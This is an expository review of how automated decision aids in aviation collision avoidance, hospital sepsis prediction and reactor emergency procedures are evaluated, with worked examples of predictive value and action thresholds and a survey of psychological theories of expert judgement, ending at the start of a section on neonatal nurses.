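# Evaluating automated decision support against human heuristics and expert deliberation

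## Decision aids and the measures used to judge them

A decision aid is software that warns, diagnoses, predicts or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Pilots, hospital clinicians and reactor operators use such software, often with little time and no immediate way to check whether it is right.

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, best known as TCAS, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes in *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024). It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio and derives their range, bearing and altitude from the replies. It then estimates the time until each aircraft's closest approach, which in the simplest case is range divided by closing speed. When that time falls to between 20 and 48 seconds, depending on altitude, the crew hears "Traffic, traffic". This traffic advisory prompts them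 to look for the other aircraft, and the FAA warns against manoeuvring on it alone. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows at between 15 and 35 seconds, for example "Climb, climb", along with the vertical speed to fly. The FAA wants an "instinctive, immediate reaction" within five seconds, even against an instruction from air traffic control. The crew may refuse if the manoeuvre would endanger the flight, or if they definitely have the other aircraft in sight and can keep clear of it. A crew that refuses becomes responsible for separation, and the aircraft they can see may not be the one that triggered the advisory.

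Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is a common target of decision aids on hospital wards. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, also sells a sepsis model. The second version was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025, according to company figures in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The first version used demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). The second gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and an alert appears when the score crosses a threshold set by the health system. The alert is meant to prompt the clinician to consider starting treatment, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction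 Model of Sepsis*. The clinician decides whether to examine the patient, order cultures, give antibiotics or dismiss the alert.

In a reactor control room, the decision aid is a procedure. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear industry adopted symptom-based emergency procedures, written on paper, that let a crew restore the plant's safety functions without first working out what has gone wrong. Westinghouse's *Computerized Procedures System* puts these procedures on a screen, monitors plant data and shows the operator the status of each step. O'Hara, Higgins and Stubler, in *Computerization of Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Operating Procedures*, sort such systems by how much of each task the software does: none, advice only (the screen recommends starting Pump A and the operator starts it), a share of the task, or all of it. Where software and crew share the monitoring,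 operators supply information the instruments do not, such as the position of a valve without a sensor. They also need to notice when the procedure no longer suits the state of the plant, and O'Hara and colleagues listed how to preserve that independent view among the problems still needing research. The technology has spread slowly. NS Energy reports that the Beznau plant in Switzerland uses computerized emergency procedures, but Ulrich, Folk and colleagues, in *Digital Procedure Systems for Nuclear Reactors*, a conference paper of July 2026, count only one commercial plant in the United States that uses digital procedures.

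A decision aid can leave most of the work to the person using it. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, describe Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 whose engine broke apart after take-off from Singapore in 2010. The crew spent more than 90 minutes working through alerts from the aircraft's monitoring system, which often prescribed the same actions again, while a fuel leak put the aircraft increasingly out of balance. They arrived at a plan for landing only after they set the alerts aside and looked for what still worked.

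### Directing attention, diagnosing, recommending

Psychologists usually sort automation by the stage of human thinking it supports. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, use four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. They built three versions of an aid for a simulated life-support system. One version diagnosed the fault, another added a list of actions, and the most automated carried out the actions once the operator had confirmed them.

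A slightly different division is more useful for judging aids. Some aids direct attention, as the traffic advisory does. Some diagnose, or name what is wrong. Others recommend an action, as the resolution advisory does, and symptom-based procedures do so without any diagnosis. The sepsis alert is hard to classify because it names a suspected condition but is wrong so often (the figures are below) that it is probably best used as a reason to go and look at the patient.

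These kinds of aid require different evidence. An attention aid has to make the person look in time, so a correct alert that comes too late is a failure. An evaluator can mark a diagnosis right or wrong if someone eventually establishes the truth. A recommendation is harder to score because its value depends on what would have happened if the person had acted differently, which nobody can observe.

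The natural yardstick for a decision aid is an expert, but researchers disagree about whether heuristics or deliberation better describes skilled judgement in cockpits, control rooms and wards. A heuristic is a simple procedure that reaches a judgement using only part of the available information. Deliberation means making the effort to compare options or work through consequences, alone or in a group. The same distinction may fit the algorithms, though it is unclear whether either word properly applies to software. TCAS uses only a handful of quantities about the flight, which looks a lot like a heuristic. Its successor, ACAS Xa, combines calculations on board with a table of costs computed in advance, and allows for uncertainty about where the other aircraft is and what its pilot will do. That looks more like deliberation done beforehand.

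### How often an alarm is right

Assessing an alarm depends mainly on four quantities. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition in which the alarm sounds. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition in which it stays silent. The base rate is the share of all cases judged that have the condition. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct, which is what a clinician looking at an alert would most want to know.

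Take 10,000 patients, of whom 2% have the condition, and an aid with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Of the 200 sick patients, 160 set off the alarm. Of the 9,800 others, a tenth do so as well, which makes 980 false alarms. The aid has sounded 1,140 times and 160 of those alarms were right, or 14%. Now let the base rate fall to 0.1% and leave the aid exactly as it was. Ten patients are sick and eight set off the alarm, against 999 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of alarms are right. In general:

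positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Results from real hospitals are similar to those in the invented case. Tuttle and colleagues ran the second Epic model without showing alerts to staff during 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. Wong and colleagues studied it in live use at four US health systems, over 227,091 encounters, and compared the sites at the score that gave each one 60% sensitivity. That score ranged from 14 to 37, so the same score meant different things at different sites.

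| Case | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 2% | 80% | 90% | 14% |
| Worked example, rarer condition | 0.1% | 80% | 90% | 0.8% |
| Boston area (Tuttle and colleagues) | 3.3% | 62% | 87.6% | 14.5% |
| University of Michigan (Wong and colleagues) | 4.1% | 60% | 83% | 13% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland (Wong and colleagues) | 1.8% | 60% | 96% | 20% |

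A larger share of alarms were correct at MetroHealth than at Michigan, even though MetroHealth's base rate of sepsis was less than half as high. This was because only 4% of MetroHealth's non-septic patients set off a false alarm, compared with 17% at Michigan. A decision aid can still work when the base rate is low, but it needs high specificity.

The Michigan row overstates the share of septic patients the model flagged in time, because it excludes 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. These cases occurred in the first hour, before a blood count was available, when the developer advises against using the model's scores. Including them lowers the share from 60% to about 42%.

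The unit of counting matters even more. The 14.5% in the Boston data uses only the highest score from each hospital stay. Nurses and doctors see scores throughout a stay, so Tuttle and colleagues also went through the stays hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each high score. On that count, 4% of alarms were right, or 24 false alarms for every true one. The area under the curve (AUC) also fell, from 0.86 to 0.62. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the condition gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

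All of these figures also depend on a reference standard, the result that evaluators take as the correct answer. Wong and colleagues counted patients as septic if their organ function had worsened around the time of a suspected infection, and treated infection as suspected when clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert for a septic patient whom nobody cultured or treated would therefore have counted as a false alarm. Other evaluations use other standards, which makes comparison risky. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS, a sepsis system from Johns Hopkins, reached 82% sensitivity, with 38% of evaluated alerts confirmed. TREWS may well perform far better than the Epic model, but their figures are hard to compare because the 38% leaves out alerts that no clinician evaluated, and this version of TREWS waited for a sign of organ dysfunction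 before alerting.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

Is an alarm that is right 14% of the time a bad one? That depends on what it costs to act. Let b be the benefit of acting when the condition is present, compared with not acting, and c the cost of acting when it is absent. If the condition is present with probability p, acting gains pb on average and loses (1 − p)c. It pays when

pb > (1 − p)c

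Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(b + c) > c, so the break-even point is

p = c/(c + b)

If the benefit of a needed treatment (b) is nine times the harm of a needless one (c), the threshold is 1/10, and an alarm with a 14% chance of being true exceeds it. An equivalent rule, easier to use on a ward, is that an alarm is worth following when b/c is larger than the number of false alarms per true one. That number is about six in the worked example. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* tested a different model on 17,441 encounters and found 388 true alarms and 3,144 false ones, or about eight false alarms per true one. If b were ten times c, alarms in the worked example and from this model would both be worth following. So would the Epic model's alarms in the Boston data when counted by hospital stay (six false per true), but not when counted by the hour (24 false per true).

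In the worked example, the aid raises no alarm for 8,860 patients, of whom 40 (0.45%) are sick. If the threshold is below 0.45%, everyone should get the treatment whether or not the alarm sounds, and if it is above 14%, nobody should get it because of the alarm. The aid can improve decisions only when the threshold falls between those two figures.

This is why the same aid can be worth having in one field and useless in another. Take the version with the 0.1% base rate, whose alarms are right 0.8% of the time, and suppose a needed action does 1,000 times as much good as a needless one does harm. The threshold is then about 0.1%. In 10,000 cases the aid gives 8 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so following them all gains 8,000 units and loses 999. If the ratio is 20, the threshold is nearly 5%, and following the same alarms gains 160 and loses 999. The ratios are invented, but the cockpit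 presumably resembles the first field. A needed climb may save two aircraft, while a needless one disturbs the traffic flow and can injure people on board if the pilot overdoes it. The FAA accordingly rejects the term "nuisance alert" and wants crews to comply even with advisories that later prove unnecessary, partly because crews may not have time to tell which ones are necessary. The designers have in effect set the threshold for the pilot, whereas each health system, and then each clinician, has to set it for the sepsis model.

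*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) defines risk by both the frequency and the severity of harm. It notes that the level of risk society will tolerate differs between fields, and even between commercial and military flights of the same aircraft.

The formula treats each alarm as independent, but false alarms use up attention that staff need for later true ones. In 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the first Epic model's alerts, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The real c therefore includes some share of the true alarms that people later ignore, and that share is hard to estimate.

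### Compared with what

These numbers show whether an aid is an improvement only when it is compared with an alternative, such as an unaided expert, a panel, a simple rule, or whatever people used before. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), in *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, compared ACAS Xa with the latest version of TCAS and found in simulation that ACAS Xa would make near mid-air collisions about 20% less likely and give fewer unnecessary alerts. That is a good reason to replace TCAS with ACAS Xa, but it is little evidence of how either compares with pilots who have no such system. Computerised reactor procedures are compared with paper ones. O'Hara and colleagues found that operators generally worked faster on screen and made fewer errors in moving between steps. However, the underlying studies were either thinly documented or had methodological weaknesses, and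 risk analyses suggested that a badly implemented system could make crews less reliable.

Sepsis models are naturally compared with clinicians, and the result can depend on when the comparison is made. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives the first Epic model's reported success in identifying high-risk patients as 87%. The figure was 63% using only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% using only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's success therefore came from detecting suspicions that doctors already had. The second version did better under a similar restriction. When Wong and colleagues used only data from before the first sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis, its AUC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. When the model was right, its median lead over the clinician ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across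 the sites.

A fair comparison between an aid and an expert does not show how well they would perform together. We can extend the example of the 200 sick and 9,800 other patients by adding two invented doctors, an average one who does worse than the aid on both counts and an outstanding one who does better on both. We assume that the aid and the doctor make mistakes independently, although in practice a hard case is often hard for both. The doctor either treats every patient flagged by at least one of them or treats only the patients flagged by both.

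| Who decides | Sick patients treated (of 200) | Others treated needlessly (of 9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 160 | 980 |
| Average doctor alone | 140 | 1,470 |
| Average doctor, either suspects | 188 | 2,303 |
| Average doctor, both suspect | 112 | 147 |
| Best doctor alone | 180 | 490 |
| Best doctor, either suspects | 196 | 1,421 |
| Best doctor, both suspect | 144 | 49 |

Under the "either" rule, the average doctor treats 48 more sick patients but also gives 833 more needless treatments, about 17 for each additional sick patient treated. The best doctor treats 16 more sick patients and gives 931 more needless treatments, about 58 for each. If treating one sick patient justifies up to 20 needless treatments, the aid improves the average doctor's results and worsens the best doctor's. If it justifies up to 100, the aid improves both doctors' results, even though the best doctor was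 already better than the aid.

The review *Sepsis Alerts in Emergency Departments* includes a study of something close to the "both" rule, in which an attending physician had to confirm each alert. Specificity rose from 78% to 97.6%, and sensitivity fell from 33.3% to 10.7%. The study had only 84 patients, all aged 70 or over, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but a "both" rule should raise specificity and lower sensitivity, as happened here.

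People rarely follow either rule consistently. They trust the aid on some cases and overrule it on others. If they choose well, the person and the aid together can outperform either one alone, which researchers call complementarity. People may also rely on the aid's output instead of looking at the other evidence, which is called automation bias. In that case, the independence assumed in the table no longer holds.

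## Theories of expert judgement: heuristics, recognition and deliberation

An expert using a decision aid must decide in each case whether to follow it. How well the expert can decide depends on where their own judgement comes from, and psychologists have at least five theories about that. They also disagree about what makes a judgement good. Some check whether it follows the laws of probability, while others check whether it predicted the outcome or whether the resulting action worked. An evaluator who adopts one of these theories therefore also adopts its standard for scoring experts.

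Some of the disagreement comes from the word "heuristic", which has three meanings. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman use it to mean answering an easier question in place of the one being asked, usually without noticing. Gerd Gigerenzer, also a psychologist, means a rule that ignores part of the available information. Computer scientists mean a shortcut through a search too big to finish, which may not find the best result. For example, a delivery company might always send its van to the nearest address not yet visited, which takes no planning but sometimes produces a poor route. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) points out that chess has a best sequence of moves, but no computer can find it. A chess program that examines millions of positions and takes account of every piece is therefore still using a heuristic in the computing sense, but not in Gigerenzer's.

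### Answering an easier question

In 1955 Kahneman was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he got to know each one and could tell how they would do. Results from the officer school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt the same confidence with every new candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. He tells the story in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), written with Gary Klein, a psychologist known for studying experts who succeed. Kahneman's first study with Tversky also showed that expert intuition could fail. They asked experienced researchers, including two who had written statistics textbooks, what sample sizes they would choose for various studies. The researchers relied on intuition and chose badly, although they knew the relevant rules.

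Kahneman's later explanation was attribute substitution. If people are told that Julie is about to graduate and could read fluently at age four, and are asked to guess her grade average, most immediately think of a figure about as impressive as her early reading. They have rated her reading and converted that rating into a grade average. But early reading predicts later grades only weakly, so the best guess is much closer to the average. If the correlation were 0.3 and Julie's reading were two standard deviations above the mean, the best guess for her grades would be 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, while the intuitive guess would be two.

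*Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study* (Roth, Devorah Klein and Ernst, 2021), a review for the US Army, describes the same mistake in medicine. A physician judges how well the symptoms fit a disease and forgets how rare the disease is among such patients. Someone who takes an alarm with 80% sensitivity to mean an 80% chance of disease has made a similar substitution. In the worked example with a 2% base rate, the correct chance was 14%.

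Anchoring is a different kind of error. Suppose one group is asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, another is asked the same about $30,000, and both then estimate the average price. Kahneman and Klein expect the groups' estimates to differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the two figures. The high figure makes people think of Mercedes and BMWs, and the low one makes them think of Volkswagens. People make the estimate deliberately, but they automatically recall the cars they base it on, and they confidently deny that the first figure affected them. A risk score could influence a clinician in the same way, and careful thought afterwards might not undo the effect.

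Researchers in the heuristics and biases tradition judge answers by logic, probability theory or the best statistical use of the information. They expect people to err in a predictable direction, even after training. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1974 that heuristics are generally "quite useful", but Gigerenzer and Brighton object that researchers designed virtually every experiment to catch people breaking a rule. Such experiments can establish that a bias exists, but they are a poor guide to how often it misleads clinicians in routine work.

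### Ignoring information to predict better

It seems obvious that a judgement that uses less information will be less accurate, and that people accept this to save effort. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that it is often false. Their main example is take-the-best, a rule for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It has three parts:

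1. Search rule: look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue that tells the two apart.
3. Decision rule: choose the one that this cue favours.

A cue's validity is the share of correct answers among the pairs that it separates. Suppose that having a football team in the top league separates 50 pairs of cities and points to the larger city in 40 of them. Its validity is 40/50, or 0.8. If no cue with higher validity separates two cities and only one of them has a team, the person chooses that city and ignores the remaining cues.

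Gigerenzer and colleagues compared take-the-best with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting and adding up cues, on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics. Regression fit the original data better, but take-the-best was more accurate on new cases, even though it used an average of 2.4 cues compared with 7.7 for regression. Tallying, which counts the cues on each side and gives them equal weight, also beat regression on new cases. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences to guess the result, experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

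The explanation is statistical. A method that learns from a sample makes errors of three kinds:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the distance between the truth and the method's average answer across all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its answers change from one sample to another. Noise is the part that no method can predict. If the true value is 10, a flexible method might give 4 after one sample and 16 after another. Its average is right, so its bias is zero, but its variance is 36 and so is its total error. A rigid method might give 12 and 14. Its bias is 3 and its variance is 1, so its total error (squared bias plus variance) is 9 + 1 = 10, which makes it the better method despite its bias.

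Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with a year of London temperatures. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to samples of 30 days. More flexible curves fitted those days better, but a fairly simple curve predicted the other days best, because the very flexible ones had also fitted random variation in the sample. Take-the-best avoids a similar error by ignoring dependencies between cues, which are hard to estimate from few cases. When researchers modified it to account for those dependencies when ordering cues, its accuracy fell to the level of the more complex methods.

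Ignoring information can still reduce accuracy. In one artificial environment with unrelated cues, the version that allowed for dependencies did better than plain take-the-best. Gigerenzer therefore judges a heuristic by how well it predicts new cases in a particular environment, and expects simple rules to do well when there are many cues and few cases to learn from. Simple rules should then help a nurse with a few dozen remembered cases more than a company with hundreds of thousands of patient records, because variance shrinks as cases accumulate. These contests compared procedures run on data, so they show that an expert could do well with a simple rule, but not whether experts actually use such rules.

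### Recognising the situation

In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied commanders of firefighting crews, who had too little time to compare options. The commanders usually considered only one option, although the researchers had expected them to narrow their choice to two. A commander recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plausible action, and imagined carrying it out. If it seemed likely to work, the crew did it. If it had a flaw, the commander tried to adjust it, and turned to the next most plausible action only if that failed. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision.

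According to Roth and colleagues, an expert who recognises a situation has a sense of which goals make sense, which cues matter and what should happen next, as well as what to do. If something else happens, it is a sign that the expert has misread the situation. They describe three versions of the process. When everything is familiar, the expert acts. When the situation resembles earlier ones but differs in some respect, the expert imagines the action before taking it. When the situation is unfamiliar, the expert gathers information until it makes sense, and may then compare a few leading options.

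One of their cases concerns an Army officer flying soldiers to a house to capture a man. Three minutes away, he saw a wall around the house that had not appeared in his pre-flight images. Standard procedure was to land outside, but the soldiers had no ladders, and climbing the wall or breaking the gate would give the man time to react. The officer saw room to land inside the wall. He worked out how to angle the helicopter so the soldiers had a straight run to the door, got the ground commander's agreement, and landed there.

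Imagining that landing takes effort, and Kahneman and Klein class it as deliberate thinking. Recognition-primed decision making therefore combines an automatic step with a deliberate one, so an expert who uses it cannot be classed as only heuristic or only deliberative. A decision aid can interfere with either step. It may bring the wrong situation to mind, or take up the seconds the expert would have spent imagining the result.

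For Klein, a good decision works in the time available, and a good decision-maker has a strong record and is recognised by peers as skilled. This standard is easier to meet than Kahneman's. Kahneman and Klein point out that a clinician can do better than novices and still do worse than a statistical formula given the same information. Klein's theory predicts that an expert's first idea will usually be workable, and that novices will struggle mainly because fewer situations look familiar to them.

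Much of the original evidence comes from interviews about past incidents, which has drawbacks. In one well-known case, a commander had a bad feeling in a burning kitchen and ordered his crew out moments before the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement he did not know existed. He could not explain the order at first, and recalled only after detailed questioning that the fire had been hot but strangely quiet. He may well be right about the cue, but he identified it with an interviewer's help and after he knew the outcome. Selection is also a problem, because a commander who has a bad feeling and leaves a sound kitchen is unlikely to be interviewed about it.

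### When to trust an intuition

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they compared their findings, but they mostly agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings back information the expert has stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. A nurse who senses that an infant is ill is doing much the same thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired.

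The environment must therefore contain cues that reliably indicate what is going on, which Kahneman and Klein call high validity, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice and quick, clear feedback. They rate firefighting and medicine as fairly high in validity, and picking stocks or forecasting politics decades ahead as close to zero. Uncertain environments can also have high validity. Poker does, because good bets win more often in the long run.

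Experience with bad feedback can be worse than useless. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Kahneman and Klein also warn that an expert may be skilled at some tasks but not others. Weather forecasters, for example, predict rain better than hail. An evaluator therefore needs to know that the "expert" in a comparison is skilled at the particular task being compared.

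Settings where people use decision aids can offer valid cues but little opportunity to learn them. Range and closing speed are good cues to a mid-air collision, but pilots meet so few real ones that experience alone can teach them little. Reactor operators have the same problem with accidents. Simulators can provide some of the missing practice if they resemble the real event. Staff on a hospital ward see many possible cases of sepsis but lack reliable feedback. If a patient gets antibiotics and recovers, nobody may ever learn whether the antibiotics were necessary.

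Kahneman and Klein think that experts mostly cannot feel which of their intuitions are sound, so their confidence is a poor guide to when they should overrule a decision aid. An intuition based on skill feels the same as one that comes from unknowingly answering an easier question. Experts can be good at noticing that a case is odd, but they are much worse at judging the quality of their own hunches. Confidence often reflects how consistent the evidence is, and evidence can be consistent because it is repetitive. For example, three notes in a patient's chart may agree because they all go back to one doctor's first impression.

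This affects how a clinician should react when an aid agrees with them. If the aid mostly picks up doctors' own suspicions, as the first Epic sepsis model did, its alert may make the doctor more confident while adding very little information.

Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an intuition by the environment in which it is formed and by the person's history of learning that environment. The same reasoning led them to agree that formulas do better than people where cues are weak, because formulas apply the cues consistently.

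### One kind of thinking or two

Dual-process theory is the most general of the five, and Güss and Powell (2026) still count it among the most influential theories in cognitive psychology. It distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking, the kind needed to multiply 17 by 24. Kahneman and others call them System 1 and System 2. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, prefer Type 1 and Type 2, because many mental processes produce automatic responses and the word "system" suggests only one. In their version, Type 1 thinking produces a default answer, which Type 2 thinking may or may not replace.

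If this is right, anything that occupies working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while they use it, should hamper Type 2 thinking but not Type 1. Evans and Stanovich's main example is a 1983 experiment in which Evans and two colleagues gave people short arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Some conclusions were believable and others were not.

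| Argument | Conclusion | Judged it valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | Some highly trained dogs are not police dogs | 89% |
| Valid, unbelievable | Some vitamin tablets are not nutritional | 56% |
| Invalid, believable | Some addictive things are not cigarettes | 71% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | Some millionaires are not rich people | 10% |

Both logic and belief affected the answers, which by itself could mean that one process was weighing both. When later experimenters added time pressure or a memory task, people became less logical and belief influenced them more. Evans and Stanovich argue that if the extra burden had merely made the task harder, people should have guessed more, which could have weakened both effects.

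The best-known case against a two-way split came from Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul in 2009 and, in a sharper form, from David Melnikoff and John Bargh in 2018. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Dual-process theorists give intuition one set of features (fast, unconscious, effortless, error-prone) and deliberation the opposite set.
2. Dividing thought into two types makes sense only if the features in each set occur together.
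3. Nobody has shown that they do, and there are many counterexamples.
4. Some of the features are not even single things. People can be aware of a decision and unaware of what influenced it.
5. Psychologists should therefore drop the division.

The forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* quotes several of Melnikoff and Bargh's counterexamples. In one, a skilled typist hits the keys without thinking but never starts typing without meaning to. In another, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents, although the answer is 5. They cannot stop the wrong answer from coming to mind, but it comes only when they intend to solve the problem. A pilot's trained response to "Climb, climb" is probably another mixed case, since it is fast and well practised but still intentional.

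Evans and Stanovich accept much of the third premise and reject the second. They argue that one reliable difference is enough to distinguish two types of thinking. They propose defining Type 2 thinking by its reliance on working memory and the ability to reason about an imagined situation without confusing it with the real one. Type 1 processes run automatically once triggered. Other features, such as speed and consciousness, often accompany one type or the other but do not define it. Error does not define either type, and Evans and Stanovich call the idea that intuition causes all bad thinking perhaps the most persistent fallacy about such theories. Intuition can be accurate when it draws on practised cues, and people can still reach a wrong answer after reasoning carefully.

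Pennycook and colleagues, a group that included Evans and Stanovich, repeated the defence in 2018. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) replied in *The Insidious Number Two* that a defining feature unconnected to any other feature cannot predict anything. They also quoted members of the group who had gone on describing Type 1 thinking as fast and undemanding. The first point seems too strong, because if a kind of thinking depends on working memory, a memory task will disrupt it, whatever its other features. The second is more damaging to the way people use the theory. An evaluator who sees a pilot answer within two seconds cannot conclude from the speed alone that the pilot did not reason, or that the answer is likely to be wrong.

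In 2011, Arie Kruglanski and Gigerenzer made another argument against the split between intuitive and deliberate judgement. They argued that both follow rules, and may follow the same ones, so a single theory of rules can cover both. For example, a person could apply take-the-best at a glance or work through it with a pencil. Evans and Stanovich reply that this leaves the question open, because two different mental processes can follow rules, just as two different machines can. That seems logically correct. It also means that we can't tell how someone was thinking from the rule they used, which makes it hard to sort experts into heuristic and deliberative ones by looking at their answers.

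Other critics thought Evans and Stanovich had conceded too much to keep a distinct theory. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their paper, finds their model similar to the single-process model they oppose. *The dual-process turn* (2016) argues that redefining the two types by working memory and autonomy does not rescue the theory.

Wim De Neys, who had defended dual-process theory in 2018, later revised it in *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*. Dual-process models had usually assumed that some answers can come only from deliberation. In the bat-and-ball problem, for example, intuition would supply 10 cents and only deliberation could supply 5. De Neys objected that this doesn't explain why anyone would start deliberating. If intuition offers only 10 cents, nothing conflicts with that answer until deliberation has already begun. In his revised model, several intuitions can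 compete, including correct ones, and people start to deliberate when none is clearly stronger than the others.

An expert with one strong intuition would then act on it without pausing, whether or not it was right. Evans and Stanovich cite experiments in which people who felt sure of their first answer spent less time rethinking it, even on tasks where confidence was unrelated to accuracy. A decision aid might supply the missing conflict if it disagrees with the expert, but could remove any remaining reason to check if it agrees.

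*The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, a commentary on De Neys, argues that even his version of the approach is too restrictive and that researchers should test which features a process has. An evaluation of a decision aid would then measure speed, effort and accuracy separately rather than infer one from another.

### Being right and being consistent

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond placed intuition and analysis at opposite ends of a scale he called the cognitive continuum. Most judgement falls between them, and people move back and forth as they work. In an example from Mosier (2009), *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, a pilot judges the clouds ahead by eye, moves towards analysis to interpret a printed forecast, and uses common sense to decide whether to turn back. Evans and Stanovich accept that people reason with more or less care, but they treat this as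 variation within Type 2 thinking, and they consider even careless reasoning distinct from an automatic response.

Hammond holds that judgement goes well when its mix of intuition and analysis suits the task. Sights and sounds lend themselves to intuition, while numbers, text and display modes need analysis. Intuitive errors tend to be small and to follow a bell curve. Analysis is often exactly right but occasionally very wrong, because one bad step can ruin the result. An average error can hide this difference, so an evaluator should also look at the worst cases.

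Hammond distinguished how people think from the standard they try to meet. Correspondence means being right about the world, as when the runway is where the pilot thinks it is. Coherence means that the parts of a judgement are consistent, as when the altitude, speed, flight mode and route on the displays fit together and fit the situation. A person can do well on one and badly on the other. The distinction helps explain why the other theorists fail to address one another's arguments. Gigerenzer scores predictions against outcomes, which tests correspondence, while Kahneman and Tversky, in many of their experiments, score answers against logic or probability, which tests coherence.

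Mosier, a psychologist who studies pilots, argues that automation has shifted pilots' main work from correspondence to coherence. Early airmail pilots depended on what they could see, so they followed railway tracks and avoided cloud. In a modern airliner, the instruments are so reliable that the pilot can usually trust them as long as they all agree. The goal is still correspondence, since the aircraft has to avoid mountains, but the pilot reaches it mainly through coherence, by checking that every relevant display is consistent with the rest. Mosier concludes that this takes more analysis than flying by eye did.

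Her clearest example is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft was in a different mode, in which the setting "–33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. At a typical approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses only about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft came down roughly four times as fast as the crew intended and hit a mountain. The two settings looked very similar on the panel. The crew could have caught the mistake by comparing the setting with the mode and the rate of descent, but at a quick glance the setting would have seemed correct.

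Mosier thinks designers make such mistakes more likely. They favour pictures and colours that pilots can take in at a glance, even though the numbers behind them still need analysis, and they often hide the data pilots would need to check what the system is doing. A decision aid that shows only its conclusion causes the same problem, since the user has nothing to compare it with. Her wider claim that many, perhaps most, errors in automated cockpits are failures of coherence rests on a handful of accidents and earlier studies of pilots confused about modes. She does not count errors by type, so the proportion is uncertain.

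Mosier acknowledges that coherence also has limits. Even when every cockpit system agrees, landing is unsafe if a truck has stalled on the runway. In 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 lost all its hydraulics, and the crew had to fly largely by feel. Mosier extends her argument to other high-technology workplaces. It probably applies fairly well to a reactor control room, except where a valve has no sensor and someone has to check it in person. It applies less well to a hospital ward, because blood pressure, temperature and laboratory results indicate sepsis only with some probability. They can all be accurate and consistent with one another while the diagnosis they suggest is wrong.

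## Studies of how pilots, reactor operators and clinicians decide

Psychologists have studied how experts decide by interviewing them about past cases, filming them in simulators, reading accident investigations and setting them experimental tasks. In the studies below, the experts had no software to diagnose the problem or recommend an action, although the reactor crews did have written procedures. The studies mostly suggest that experts recognise that something is wrong and then reason about what it is. How much recognition or reasoning a study finds depends partly on its method, because interviewers who ask about hunches are told about moments of recognition, while researchers who film a team's discussion mostly record reasoning.

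### Noticing that something is wrong

Some of the best-known evidence for expert intuition comes from nurses in neonatal intensive care. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) found that some of these nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. Kahneman and Klein recount that the nurses could not at first explain how they knew. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter discussed particular cases with them in detail and identified the cues they had used, including several not yet described in the nursing or medical literature. A few of these cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

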